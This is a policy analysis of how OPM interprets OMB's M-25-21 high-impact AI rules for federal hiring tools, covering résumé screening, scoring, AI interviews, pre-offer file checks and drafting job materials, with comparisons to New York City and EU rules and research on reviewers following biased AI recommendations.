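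The more of the application an official reads, the stronger the case for exempting the tool, but the less time the tool saves. An agency might still benefit if the AI finds the relevant passage quickly and the official then reads the rest with that passage in mind. But if the agency expects the tool to cut reading time by 90%, its specialists are probably not reviewing the record in the way Kupor requires.

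### What the text of M-25-21 supports

OPM's best textual evidence is Vought's footnote 27, which recognizes that AI can be used in a sensitive area without being a principal basis for a decision, so a reading that covers every tool used on an applicant must be wrong. But the footnote gives no test for identifying the exempt tools. Someone who prefers the causal reading could take it to refer to AI that has little effect on the result.

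OPM could also argue from the history of the rules, though Kupor does not. The presumption in Young's 2024 memorandum extended to AI that agencies used to "significantly influence" outcomes, but Vought dropped that wording. Young's definition also used "principal basis", so she presumably meant something different by the two phrases. If OMB had wanted a test of influence in 2025, it could have kept "significantly influence".

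Critics can cite the sentence on human oversight, but it supports their case only a little. It rules out a defense based only on an official's signature, and Kupor includes the same point in his own test. It does not cover cases where the official has really examined the record.

Section 7 of M-25-21 is more awkward for OPM. The risks it describes include AI that "merely informs" a decision, a phrase Kupor uses for outputs he considers exempt. They also include cases where the people involved do not know "how or to what extent the AI influenced" the decision, as with the specialist who skimmed past the family firm.

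OPM can correctly answer that this passage defines "risks from the use of AI", a broader idea than high-impact AI. But M-25-21 also tells agencies to evaluate an output's "potential risks" when they decide whether the high-impact definition applies, so the two ideas are connected. An agency that looks only at where the justification comes from has skipped part of what OMB asked it to consider. Kupor repeats the instruction in a softer form throughout his table, where agencies are "encouraged" to follow M-25-21 when they evaluate the output and its risks.

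The connection may be even closer than the published text suggests. In a footnote to the sentence on human oversight, Vought refers readers to Section 6 for more details "to assist with risk determinations". But Section 6 only lists the presumed high-impact uses, and risk and human oversight are discussed in Section 7. M-25-21 gets at least one other section number wrong, citing Section 6 for the definition of high-impact AI, which is in Section 5. If the footnote was supposed to refer to Section 7, OMB meant agencies to use the "merely informs" passage when deciding what is high-impact. This is a guess about a drafting mistake, and OMB could settle it with a one-line correction.

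The text allows OPM's reading but does not require it. It gives OPM good grounds for rejecting a test that any AI influence would satisfy. It gives much less support to the idea that having one good justification for a decision prevents an AI output from being another principal basis for it.

### The main outside objection

Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions for the governance process. But he objected to the test because a tool can have a "really significant impact" on an outcome without an agency considering it high-impact, which exempts the agency from applying the risk management practices. He noted that several agencies had already used similar logic in their public inventories of AI uses.

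His "most striking example" was the use of AI to help evaluate applicants. AI can assess and summarize candidates and make recommendations about them, and he expects all of this to strongly influence who gets the job. He also stressed that an agency can still use a tool labeled high-impact but has to apply commonsense safeguards. Kupor agrees that the label does not prohibit use.

Anex-Ries applies something close to the causal reading. OPM could reply that OMB chose a different test, and that OPM's own version already covers the worst cases, where officials follow recommendations without checking the applications. OPM could add that an exempt résumé screener still gets some checking, because sampling its accuracy is a condition of the exemption.

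This is a fair defense of OPM's legal reading, but it does not fully answer his concern. Kupor's sampling only has to be good enough to support the official's reliance on the tool, while the minimum practices would also require an impact assessment of the tool itself. That assessment seems worth having for a tool that sorts thousands of applicants, even if every official reads carefully, because a small bias in the summaries could affect many people without being visible in any one file. The criticism is stronger as an argument that OMB should change the definition than as an argument that OPM has misread it.

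He had written about the same gap between paperwork and practice before the memo came out. In April 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) summarized his analysis of agencies' first year under M-25-21 as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice" and listed unclear requirements and reduced resources among the causes. The memo clarifies one requirement but gives agencies no extra staff to check whether their reviewers are reading the files.

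The memo has had little other public criticism. Government Executive and MeriTalk reported its contents without quoting outside experts. No federal employee union, civil rights organization, member of Congress or employment law firm appears to have published a detailed response by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that they agree with the memo, because an interpretive memo on an internal White House policy is easy to overlook until someone loses a job because of it.

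### How New York City and the EU draw the line

Other governments have had to decide when hiring software matters enough to regulate. New York City's Local Law 144 and the EU's AI Act show two different ways to handle an AI summary that a person then reviews, though neither governs a US agency hiring in Washington.

Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. The tool must produce a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. Under the city's rules, it is covered in three situations:

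- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a human's.

An employer with a covered tool needs an independent bias audit from the past year. It must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

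Suppose a recruiter at a Manhattan accounting firm reads each résumé alongside a factual AI summary. New York's law probably does not apply, because a prose summary is not a score or a classification. If the summary ends with "not qualified", it contains a classification, but the law still does not apply as long as the recruiter gives at least one other factor equal or greater weight. Under M-25-21, two outputs can each be a principal basis. New York's test is narrower because an output must outweigh every other criterion, and only one can do so. OPM's reading brings the federal rule closer to New York's in practice.

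The EU's AI Act starts from the opposite assumption, classifying systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions, the most relevant here being that it only performs a preparatory task for a human assessment.

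The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and the definition mentions performance at work. A tool that only indexes or translates résumés could probably use the exemption, but an AI summary that describes how well an applicant meets the job's requirements probably could not, even if the recruiter reads the résumé carefully afterwards.

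| What the recruiter does | OPM's reading of M-25-21 | New York City | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the résumé and a factual AI summary | Usually not high-impact | Probably not covered | High-risk if the summary evaluates the applicant |
| Reads the résumé and treats an AI score as one factor among several | Not high-impact if the record independently justifies the decision | Covered only if the score has the most weight or overrules other conclusions | High-risk |
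| Follows the AI score without reading the résumé | High-impact | Covered | High-risk |

OPM's and the EU's rules differ most when a person reviews the application properly. Under OPM's rules, the quality of that review can take the tool out of the high-impact category. The EU classifies a tool mainly by what its developer designed it to do, so a recruiter's careful review does not change the category. This makes the EU's classification easier to predict before anyone uses the tool, but it also means that some harmless summaries are regulated.

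In each system, the party that first decides whether the rules apply would benefit from an exemption. That party is the agency under M-25-21, the employer in New York, and usually the tool's supplier in the EU. The EU supplier must document its assessment before selling the tool.

New York City has enforced its law since July 2023, although a state audit in December 2025 criticized its enforcement as weak. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have applied its duties for high-risk hiring tools from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU then both backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

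## Evaluating applicants: screening, recommending and scoring

OPM's reading is more demanding for some hiring steps than for others. A table attached to Kupor's memo covers common uses of AI, three of which concern individual applicants: screening their documents, recommending whom to reject or choose, and scoring them. All three are presumed high-impact, so an agency has to treat such a tool as high-impact until it documents facts that show otherwise.

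For all three uses, an official must review the whole application package, of which the AI's summary is only one part, and base the decision on it. The official must also justify the decision from the application itself, and would have to reach the same result from the source documents. Kupor adds further conditions for each use.

Press summaries often dropped or loosened these conditions. Under its headline, FedScoop wrote that AI for evaluating applicants likely escapes the extra scrutiny, and it gave part of the test only later in the article. Edwards (2026), in *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, also put the conclusion in a bullet point at the top and the need for independent review further down. Government Executive wrote that the tools would typically be exempt if a human independently reviews the record "or other safeguards are in place", but Kupor's other safeguards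 are in addition to the review, not an alternative to it. MeriTalk was more careful and explained that agencies must still assess their own workflows. Résumé screening is not exempt by default, but an HR office that read only the bullet points could conclude that it is.

### Screening résumés and eligibility documents

The screening entry covers résumés and other documents, including those that prove veterans' preference, citizenship, Selective Service registration, a disability or marriage to a service member. The AI may find and extract the relevant passages and summarize them against the eligibility rules. Each output must identify its source document, which the official must be able to open. The agency must also use sampling to establish the tool's accuracy, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant.

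These conditions are easy to meet for a simple form. If the AI extracts a discharge date from a veteran's papers, an HR specialist can check it in a few seconds, though the tool saves little time because the specialist could have found the date almost as quickly. The conditions are harder to meet for a résumé, because the experience that qualifies an applicant may be spread over several jobs and described in words that don't match the job announcement.

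The use becomes high-impact again if officials in practice ratify the AI's outputs without reviewing the record.

Kupor's entry is also a little inconsistent. It lists tools that "recommend eligibility determinations", but its conditions describe an AI that only finds, extracts and summarizes. A tool that ends its summary with "not eligible" does more than that, so an agency using one would be wise to meet the stricter conditions for recommendations as well.

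Staff may also use AI to screen applicants without their agency having planned it. OPM's administrative staff can use Copilot, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on their work computers, according to CBS News. If an HR specialist with similar access asks a chatbot to summarize a résumé, she might not meet Kupor's conditions even if she then reads every page herself, because nobody has checked the accuracy of a sample of that chatbot's résumé summaries for that job.

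### Recommending rejections and explaining matches

The entry on recommendations covers two tasks. The AI gives HR a list of applicants who seem to lack the minimum qualifications, and it writes "match rationales", short explanations of how well an applicant fits the job, which HR and the hiring manager use when they refer or select candidates.

A rationale must cite specific application material and the job analysis factors it relies on. The selecting official must record an independent conclusion in the file. Kupor tells agencies to treat the AI use as high-impact if these requirements are not met.

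He is especially wary of recommendations against an applicant. Suppose the AI writes that an accountant "does not show one year of auditing experience", and the specialist writes in the file, "lacks one year of auditing experience". If the specialist hasn't checked the résumé, her justification came from the AI and the use is high-impact. A better entry would note that the applicant worked as an auditor for ten months and did no audits in an earlier bookkeeping job. But when the AI is right, a specialist who has read everything may honestly write much the same sentence, so similar wording is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that she skipped the reading.

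The extra care for adverse recommendations works well at the minimum-qualifications stage, where one applicant's result doesn't depend on another's, but less well when candidates compete. Suppose a manager has 12 names on a certificate, the AI writes enthusiastic rationales for four of them, and the manager interviews only those four. The AI recommended against nobody, yet the other eight missed out on an interview partly because of what it wrote about the four. Kupor's general conditions still apply, so the manager should have read all 12 packages, but his specific warning about adverse recommendations wouldn't alert anyone to the problem.

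### Scoring and ranking

When an AI tool scores applicants, an official must certify the crediting plan. Each score must trace to specific elements of the plan and to the applicant's own responses. The official must then review how the tool reached the score, confirm that the plan yields that score, and certify it.

The use of AI is high-impact if nobody can trace the score this way or if the certifying official cannot review the method. Kupor says the output then "likely" serves as a principal basis for the decision, even if a human certifies it, because no independent record supports the result. A model trained on past hires that gives an accountant 84.3 points without reasons would therefore make the use high-impact.

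It is unclear how much the official has to read. Kupor allows the official to review the derivation of a score "in summary form", which could mean a one-page breakdown of points, but he also repeats the condition about the entire package. The wording suggests that OPM combined two drafts. In the sentence about traceable scores, the plan and the applicant's submission "supply the justification", as if traceability were enough by itself, but the table lists it as the last of four conditions that must all be met. The safer reading is that all four apply.

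The scoring entry also lacks the sampling condition that Kupor sets for screening. This omission is strange, because a score can decide whether the manager ever sees an applicant, and a tool could score thousands of people slightly too low without any single score looking wrong. An agency should sample its scores even though the entry doesn't require it.

### How much time AI saves on 300 applications

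Suppose 300 people apply for an accountant job. The times in this example are invented because no one seems to have published a measurement of how long HR specialists spend on each application.

The new federal standard for résumés is two pages, according to the *Hiring FAQ* from USDS, a White House technology unit, which warns applicants that its team will not read past the second page. But an application package may also include a transcript, questionnaire answers and veterans' papers. Without AI, a specialist takes 12 minutes per package: 5 to read it, 4 to compare it with the requirements and 3 to write down the reasons. Reading only an AI summary and approving its conclusion takes 2 minutes.

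| Method (invented times) | Minutes per package | Total hours | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading without AI | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| AI summary alone | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Full reading with AI citations | 9 | 45 | 15 |
| Full reading with AI citations, plus a check of 30 packages | 9, and 12 more for each package in the check | 51 | 9 |

The AI summary alone saves 50 hours because the specialist never opens the applications. Not opening them makes the use high-impact under Kupor's test.

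The best reply builds on Starr's example of highlighted résumé lines, where the official still reads everything but spends less time searching. With citations to the résumé and transcript, the specialist in the example compares a package with the requirements in 2 minutes instead of 4 and writes up the reasons in 2 instead of 3. She still spends 5 minutes reading. The citations save 15 hours, 30% of what the summary alone would save.

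The agency also has to check the tool's accuracy on a sample of packages. If a second specialist reads 30 of them without seeing the AI's output, that takes 6 hours and reduces the saving to 9 hours. An agency could spend less time on this per vacancy by spreading the sample over several similar vacancies. Highlighting might also help people read faster. If it cut reading time from 5 minutes to 3, the agency would save another 10 hours, but it would be hard to tell faster reading from skimming.

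The example may even be too favorable to AI, because specialists probably don't read every package in full today. Suppose 120 of the applicants clearly lack a required qualification, and a specialist working without AI takes 3 minutes to spot this in each package. Screening then takes 42 hours. If Kupor's condition means that an official must review every package in full, screening with AI takes 45 hours, not counting any time spent on sampling. He can't have intended this. A more sensible reading would let the official stop once a source document settles the question and nothing else in the package could change the answer.

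A saving of 9 hours is about one working day for one specialist. By Starr's figures, the government has to cut the average hiring time by seven days to reach its target of 80 days. AI that meets the conditions could still help, particularly in HR offices with a backlog, but it won't transform the screening stage.

An agency that wants the larger saving could accept the high-impact label and carry out the minimum practices. If these took 1,000 hours of staff time in the first year (another invented number), the agency would recover them after 25 vacancies of this size, because reading only the summaries saves 41 hours more per vacancy than the careful method. The actual number of vacancies would be higher, because high-impact tools still need suitable human oversight and rejected applicants may be entitled to a human review. But for a large agency that hires accountants all year, the exemption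 might be worth less than it seems. The agency would also learn from the testing how many qualified applicants it was missing by relying on summaries.

There is also some evidence that more human attention can improve the result. USDS's *Changing how the government hires technical talent* describes pilots that began in 2019 at the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Park Service. Subject-matter experts worked with HR to assess applicants before anyone counted as qualified. They found 22% of applicants qualified at Health and Human Services and 11% at the Park Service. Both shares were lower than in the agencies' previous hiring rounds, but the agencies selected more people, 7 and 13 respectively. The numbers are small, and the method included structured interviews as well as résumé reviews, so closer reading of résumés may not explain the increase. Still, a hiring round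 that produces more hires can save more time than faster screening.

### When officials read only the top 20

Now suppose the AI scores and ranks all 300 accountants, and an official carefully reads the top 20 packages, which takes 3 hours at 9 minutes each. The official's review can justify the decisions about those 20 people. The other 280 went no further only because of the AI's ranking, so its output is a principal basis for excluding them. This is close to the AI that "silently declines to take an action" in OMB's list of risks.

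Every ranked list has a cutoff, as the agency could reasonably point out, and nobody considers it improper that managers don't see every applicant under the Rule of Many. But the cutoff is only as good as the scores, and if the AI produced them, Kupor's conditions for scoring apply to the person in 21st place as much as to the person in first.

An official could try to meet them by certifying all 300 scores. If checking a summary of how the AI reached each score takes 3 minutes, the 280 lower scores take 14 hours and the whole job takes 17, compared with 60. The wording about summaries doesn't make clear whether this is allowed. If the official must also read every package, the job takes 45 hours again. OPM could settle this with one sentence, which would be especially useful to agencies with hundreds of applicants.

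Sampling the lower-ranked applications is only a limited check. Suppose 14 of the 280 applications that the AI ranked below the cutoff belong above it. A random sample of 30 would contain 1.5 of them on average, and would have about a 20% chance of containing none. An agency that samples across many vacancies will eventually notice a problem this large, but by then it will have filled some of the jobs.

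### AI as the only scorer

Under Kupor's scoring entry, OPM exempts a tool that does all the scoring only if an official can check each score, does so, and certifies the results. These conditions appear below the entry's heading, which includes AI scores "with or without" review by an official and AI as the "sole scoring instrument". Someone who reads only the heading could think that OPM exempts tools that score applicants entirely on their own.

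How easily an official can confirm a score depends on the crediting plan. If the plan gives 2 points for each year of auditing experience, the official can count the years. But an agency hardly needs AI to award those points, since a fixed formula could do it, and M-25-21's definition of AI excludes fixed formulas.

AI is more useful where the plan calls for judgment. Suppose the plan awards up to 10 points for a written answer about resolving a dispute over accounts, and includes examples of strong and weak answers. The AI gives an applicant 7. The official reads the answer and would have given 6, but can see why someone might choose 7. The plan doesn't yield a single correct score here, so she can't confirm that 7 is the score it yields, only that both 6 and 7 are reasonable. When HR ranks applicants by exact score, that one-point difference could decide who reaches the manager.

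Human scorers disagree in the same way, so this is no reason to ban AI scoring. An agency could compare a sample of the AI's scores with scores from two specialists who work without it, allowing for how much the specialists disagree with each other. It should also check whether the AI consistently gives lower scores than both specialists to particular kinds of answers.

### The CodeSignal interviews

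The Tech Force's AI interviews don't fit neatly into any of these entries. Under the plan CBS News reported in September 2026, CodeSignal's AI agents would ask standardized questions, then record and summarize the audio for hiring managers to evaluate later.

CBS News does not specify which interview the AI takes over. A Tech Force announcement on USAJOBS that closed on 17 July did not mention AI interviews. Under the process it described, applicants filled in a questionnaire and took online tests, and anyone below the passing score was eliminated. The rest had a résumé review, then an interview to check that they met the minimum qualifications. Those who passed went on an unranked list, with veterans ahead of the others, and agencies held their own interviews before making offers. The program's first lists, in March, also contained only people who had passed a technical assessment, a résumé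 review and a screening interview, according to Federal News Network (2026).

Many applicants fail the interviews that come before the list. CodeSignal's *How OPM is replacing self-reported skills with technical skill assessments* gives pass rates for an earlier version of the process, in which the company supplied only the skills tests. About 80% of the people who passed its test passed a screening interview, and about 55% of those then passed a technical interview. So of every 100 people who passed the test, about 44 reached hiring managers. If the AI takes over one of these interviews, someone still has to decide who fails, and the classification depends on how that person decides.

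Kupor's table is a poor guide to AI interviews. His conditions assume that the applicant's documents exist before the AI reads them, while an AI interviewer helps create the record by asking the questions. His scoring entry also assumes a crediting plan, but the Tech Force hires under Schedule A, which does not require the usual rating and ranking, as LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains. A pass-or-fail interview is closer to screening for minimum qualifications. Kupor describes his table as illustrative, so the government can apply the screening conditions to such an interview by analogy.

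The recording would then be the source document. Reviewing the record would mean listening to the recording or reading the full transcript before deciding, not just reading the AI's summary. This would preserve more of the time saved by using AI than résumé screening does, because nobody has to schedule or conduct the interview. An official could read the transcript of a half-hour conversation in perhaps 20 minutes, at any time of day. The program could also interview people it otherwise wouldn't have time for.

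The software is harder to exempt if it scores applicants as well as summarizing their interviews. CodeSignal advertises AI interviewers for government that ask follow-up questions and "score responses". CodeSignal's *AI Interviewer* presents scoring as the main selling point and argues that a manager who reads a summary still doesn't know if the candidate can do the job. CBS News mentions recordings and summaries but no scores. If scoring is turned on, the program would have to trace each score to the applicant's answers and to an adopted scoring guide.

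The simplest route might be the exemption for pilots. CBS News calls the project a pilot, but the certification that OMB requires from a Chief AI Officer does not appear to be public. The project also may not be limited enough to qualify. The Tech Force is tiny compared with the roughly 150,000 people the government hires each year, but CBS News reported that the program would use CodeSignal on its applicant pool and did not mention a smaller trial group. The program also hires on a rolling basis, so the pilot would need its own end date.

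Applicants should be able to opt out when possible. The July announcement called the outside technical test voluntary but said that applicants had to complete it to stay in consideration. An AI interview on those terms would give applicants no real choice. The program could offer a human interviewer instead, which seems possible because people conducted these interviews before.

Without a certified pilot, the government would have to either determine that the interviews aren't high-impact or follow all the minimum practices, unless the Chief AI Officer waived some of them. That determination looks defensible if scoring is turned off and an official reviews every interview before anyone fails. It is unclear who that official would be, since OPM assesses Tech Force applicants but other agencies hire them. A manager at the hiring agency can review the interviews of applicants on the list but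 never sees those who failed earlier, so OPM would have to review those interviews itself.

The hiring agency may then review the successful candidates again. In earlier shared hiring efforts, agencies did not trust screening they had not run themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. Some agencies screened candidates two or three times, which created more work than separate hiring would have. Agencies may trust interviews conducted by software even less, although they can judge the recorded answers for themselves.

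By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of when the AI interviews began, how many people had taken one or how the results compared with those of human interviewers. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported in November that about 500 people had started work, half the goal for the first group, and did not mention the interviews. Kupor also planned more hiring drives for individual departments within the program, and if those use the AI interviews too, it will be harder to call the pilot limited. Faster interviews would not remove every delay. In June, the Department of Energy's chief information officer complained about how long it takes to bring people on board after they are chosen.

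## Checks before a job offer, drafting job materials and analysing past hires

AI can also help after a manager has picked someone, when HR checks the paperwork before making the final offer. By then the staffing case file holds many documents. The National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2017) lists among them the job analysis and crediting plan, every application with its attachments, the ratings, any drug test records, the certificate with the manager's notes, and the job offer.

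Checking such a file mostly means comparing documents. OPM's *Delegated Examining Action Review* (2025), a checklist for reviewers, covers whether transcripts support the education applicants claimed and whether the manager signed and dated the certificate. It also covers whether HR compared questionnaire answers with the rest of the application before referring applicants to the manager.

Some of these checks look easy to automate. When a candidate turns down a job, OPM's *Delegated Examining Operations Handbook* (2019) requires a written statement from the candidate or a signed summary of the conversation. Without either, HR must change the entry from "declined" to "not selected". This matters most for veterans, because a manager can choose a non-veteran once the veterans ranked above that person have declined. A tool could find every "declined" entry without either document.

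Kupor considers this kind of review usually not high-impact because the AI only points out paperwork problems. An HR official then resolves them and decides if the offer can go ahead. He sets three limits:

- An official must verify any flag that could remove a candidate against the source documents before acting on it.
- The absence of a flag cannot replace a certification that an official has to make.
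- The output may not influence a candidate's rating, ranking or "performance-based eligibility". If it would, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

The second limit applies to files that look clean. After a manager returns a certificate, HR audits it to certify that the selections followed the rules and that the agency applied veterans' preference correctly. OPM wants this done before the new employee's first day, because an improper selection can invalidate the job offer and affect later appointments. An HR specialist whose tool has found nothing wrong in 50 files may be tempted to sign the 51st without opening it. If that file shows a non-veteran chosen over a veteran without approval, the specialist has certified an illegal selection and is still responsible for it, even though the tool flagged nothing.

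### A missing transcript

A manager chooses an accountant who qualifies through her college courses, and the tool flags her file as missing a transcript. The specialist checks the attachments. If the transcript is there under the name "scan_004", the specialist closes the flag and the offer goes ahead.

If it really is missing, the next step depends on the agency's policy on incomplete applications. The current checklist and OPM's *Delegated Examining Action Review* (2010) both allow an agency without a policy to judge the application on what it contains or ask for more information. The 2010 version treated an official transcript as an unnecessary burden at the application stage, while the current one lets agencies ask for transcripts with the application.

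If the specialist asks for the transcript and it shows 21 credit hours in accounting when the job requires 24, the agency can't hire the applicant. The transcript and the requirement justify that decision. The flag only prompted the specialist to check, so this use stays within Kupor's limits.

If HR had already rejected five other applicants for not sending a transcript, it would be unfair to ask only the chosen candidate for hers, and the checklist covers whether the agency applied its policies consistently. The specialist should also find out how the candidate passed the qualifications review without any evidence of her courses. A tool that checks only the selected person's file would miss both problems.

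### A suspected false claim of veteran status

Now suppose the accountant claimed veterans' preference, and the tool flags a "possible false claim" because the name on her discharge papers doesn't match her résumé. The specialist reads the papers, asks her about them and learns that she married after leaving the army. This is still within the limits, because the specialist checked the flag before doing anything that could lose her the job.

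The agency clearly crosses the line if it withdraws the offer or takes away her preference because of the flag alone, since the AI's output is then the justification for the decision.

The use is harder to classify if the flag is right. The papers might show that her service doesn't qualify for preference. If the agency used category rating and the certificate includes one other veteran, the manager now has to select him or get permission to pass him over. *Rule of Many Part 2* (2025), a set of OPM slides, confirms that the new ranking system doesn't change how veterans' preference is applied. In this case, the flag has changed the order of the list and perhaps who gets the job.

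Under Kupor's general test, the use could still be exempt, because the discharge papers justify the change. But his third limit rules out any *influence* on ranking, and nobody would have reopened the ranking without the flag. The use is therefore high-impact if this limit is read literally, even when an official has verified everything. That reading is close to the causal reading of "principal basis" that he avoids elsewhere.

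He may not have meant to go that far. His table lists "procedural errors" among the things the tool can look for, and many of the serious errors in a certificate concern the order of candidates. The tool would be much less useful if it couldn't look for them. On a milder reading, it could point to a document but not decide who has preference or propose a new order. Until OPM clarifies this, an agency could use AI to check veterans' documents earlier, during screening. Kupor explicitly covers that use and requires sampling for accuracy. The pre-offer tool could then check only for missing paperwork.

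Calling the claim "false" is also a problem because the candidate may have misunderstood which military service counts. In its manual on suitability, the review of an applicant's character and conduct, OPM (2026) explains that a wrong answer does not by itself prove that she meant to deceive. A deliberate false statement that could affect preference is much more serious. For competitive service jobs, only OPM can take a suitability action on that ground, and the manual allows no mitigating circumstances.

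An agency that suspects deception therefore has to refer the case. But OPM's *Implementation Guide* (2026) doesn't accept a "raw allegation" or an unvalidated alert from the government's continuous vetting system. The agency must first develop the case by contacting the person or investigating, and include any explanation the person has given. An AI flag deserves no more trust than an unvalidated alert. It would be better for the tool to report "name on discharge papers differs from résumé" and leave out any guess about the person's honesty.

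### When a wrong flag delays an offer

Flags can do harm even if HR eventually clears them. Kupor recognizes that "approving, delaying, or withholding" a final offer affects access to employment. A candidate who waits two extra weeks may accept a job elsewhere, and the file would show only that the candidate declined. Losing candidates this way is one of the problems of slow hiring that Starr wants AI to reduce.

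The limits are weaker here because Kupor requires verification of flags that would remove a candidate, and a flag about a missing signature usually just delays the offer. But he also says the AI cannot be a principal basis for delaying an offer. If the agency's software automatically puts an offer on hold whenever the tool raises a flag, the flag is the only justification for the hold, so the use should count as high-impact even if a specialist lifts the hold a few days later.

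Delays caused by wrong flags could easily go unnoticed in the government's usual measure of hiring speed, the average time to hire. In an invented example, a tool checks 1,000 selections a year and wrongly holds up 5% of them for six working days each. The average rises by only 0.3 working days, but 50 people wait more than a week longer. The agency would need to count wrong flags and the days of delay they cause. It could also let the offer proceed while someone checks minor flags, and stop it only when an official has found a real problem.

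### Drafting job materials

Kupor divides AI drafting into two groups. The first covers position descriptions, job announcements and evaluation statements, in which classifiers explain how they classified a job. As with USA Class, this use counts as high-impact unless the responsible official carries out a documented review that includes checking the draft against OPM's classification and qualification standards.

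The second group covers job analyses, qualification requirements, crediting plans and interview questions. These need the same review, plus independent validation against the job's actual duties. The agency must also document that the criteria are job-related, and finish all this before using them on applicants. Without documented validation, the use should again count as high-impact.

This extra condition makes sense because a bad criterion affects everyone who applies. Suppose the AI adds a requirement for a year's experience with the agency's own accounting software to the accountant job. If 300 people apply and 90 otherwise qualified applicants lack that experience, the requirement excludes all 90. By comparison, a screening tool that misjudged 5% of the applications would get 15 wrong.

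Careful screening doesn't help the 90. An HR specialist could read every page of their applications, find no experience with the software and write an accurate explanation for each rejection. Every file would pass Kupor's test for screening, because the test covers only whether the official applied the requirement properly, not whether the requirement was justified. Other people may read the announcement and never apply, so they won't appear in any file.

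AI seems especially likely to make this mistake if it learns from old government documents, as USA Class did. Managers can also have that tool base a new description on an existing one, according to FedManager's *OPM Debuts AI Tool to Cut Hiring Paperwork*. Old descriptions may mention systems that only current federal employees have used. Under OPM's checklist, selective factors (special requirements that screen applicants out) can't demand skills that people would readily learn during normal orientation, or be so specific that they exclude everyone without federal experience. The software requirement probably breaks both rules.

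Validation can catch this only if somebody knows the job. Suppose the AI drafts the position description, uses it to draft the job analysis, and uses that to draft the crediting plan. The three documents will probably agree, and all three will mention the software. Comparing the plan with the job analysis would only show that the AI was consistent. Kupor's wording requires validation against the position's actual duties, which avoids this problem.

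An agency could ask two accountants to write down what they do in a normal month before they see the AI draft. They would then go through each requirement in the draft and ask whether a new employee needs it on the first day. Writing their own list first helps them notice what the AI left out. The file should show who took part, what they compared and what they changed. If reviewers change nothing in ten AI drafts in a row, the agency should question how closely they are reading.

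OPM's case for exempting AI is stronger for drafting job materials than for screening. If validating the materials takes six hours, that is just over a minute for each of the 300 applicants. The same experts can work on one document at length, and their corrections benefit every applicant. Kupor's condition that the drafting not affect access to employment adds little to the protection that review and validation provide, because a draft has no effect on applicants until the agency adopts it.

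Interview questions fit this approach only if the agency fixes them in advance, so that an accountant, for example, can check them before the first interview. An agency can't rely on the exemption for drafting if it uses an AI interviewer that makes up follow-up questions during the conversation, because nobody can validate those questions beforehand.

### Analyzing completed hires

The last entry in Kupor's table covers the use of AI to analyse past hiring. An agency might use it to learn where applicants drop out, which assessments predict good performance or how often managers return a certificate without choosing anyone. Kupor thinks this use is typically not high-impact, because the results describe patterns in past hiring and no decision about an individual depends on them. He asks agencies to use only as much applicant data as necessary.

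The acceptable uses of AI listed in Kupor's August memo include looking for adverse impact, which occurs when a hiring step eliminates one group at a noticeably higher rate than another. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability, and OPM removed references to them from its regulations. Agencies can still use AI to look for adverse impact, but they may be unsure what they can lawfully do if they find it.

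When an analysis suggests that HR made a mistake in a particular hire, Kupor tells agencies to send the matter through existing correction, audit or oversight processes and not to act directly on the AI's output. One such process is the yearly audit in OPM's *Required Submission of Agency Annual Delegated Examining Audit Reports*. Staff from outside the examining operation carry it out, and agencies must now send the reports to OPM. An auditor can use the case file to find out what happened, but under the National Archives schedule agencies destroy these files two years after the certificate closes, or after any related lawsuit ends if that is later. An AI analysis of five years of hiring data could therefore suggest mistakes that auditors can't check because the files are gone.

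Applying the results to an identifiable person is a new use of AI, and the agency has to assess it separately. For example, the analysis might find that accountants who changed jobs often before joining the government tend to leave within two years. The agency could use this finding to improve its retention program. If HR uses it to mark down a current applicant, HR is scoring candidates, which OMB presumes to be high-impact. A chart of selection patterns by office may reveal a single manager's choices, and using it in that manager's performance review would also be presumed high-impact.

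Kupor draws the line at "an identifiable individual", which may leave out some high-impact uses. For example, an agency could use an AI analysis to raise the cut-off score for all future accountant jobs from 85 to 90. This would keep some people off the manager's list, although nobody could name them yet. If the analysis is the main reason for the new cut-off, the use could still be high-impact, because M-25-21, unlike the 2024 rules, doesn't limit high-impact uses to decisions about a specific person. The agency should at least have someone check the analysis and justify the new score independently, as it would for an AI-drafted crediting plan.

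## What experiments show about AI screening and the people who review it

Kupor's exemptions for evaluating applicants depend on officials still judging each application for themselves when they have seen an AI's output. Starr claims that combining AI with human judgment leads to better outcomes. Researchers have tested versions of both ideas, though apparently never with federal HR specialists.

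### Reviewers follow biased recommendations

The experiment closest to résumé screening comes from the University of Washington. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online and had them choose candidates to interview for 16 kinds of job, from construction manager to housekeeper.

For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Four were about equally qualified, which the researchers had checked by asking other people to rate the work histories. Two of the four were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as their names and club memberships made clear. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who didn't pick him had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

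Participants first chose without AI. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to favor one group moderately, completely or not at all. The moderate versions copied the amount of racial bias the researchers had measured in real language models. The results for the better-paid jobs were:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
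|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favored other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 0% | 9% |

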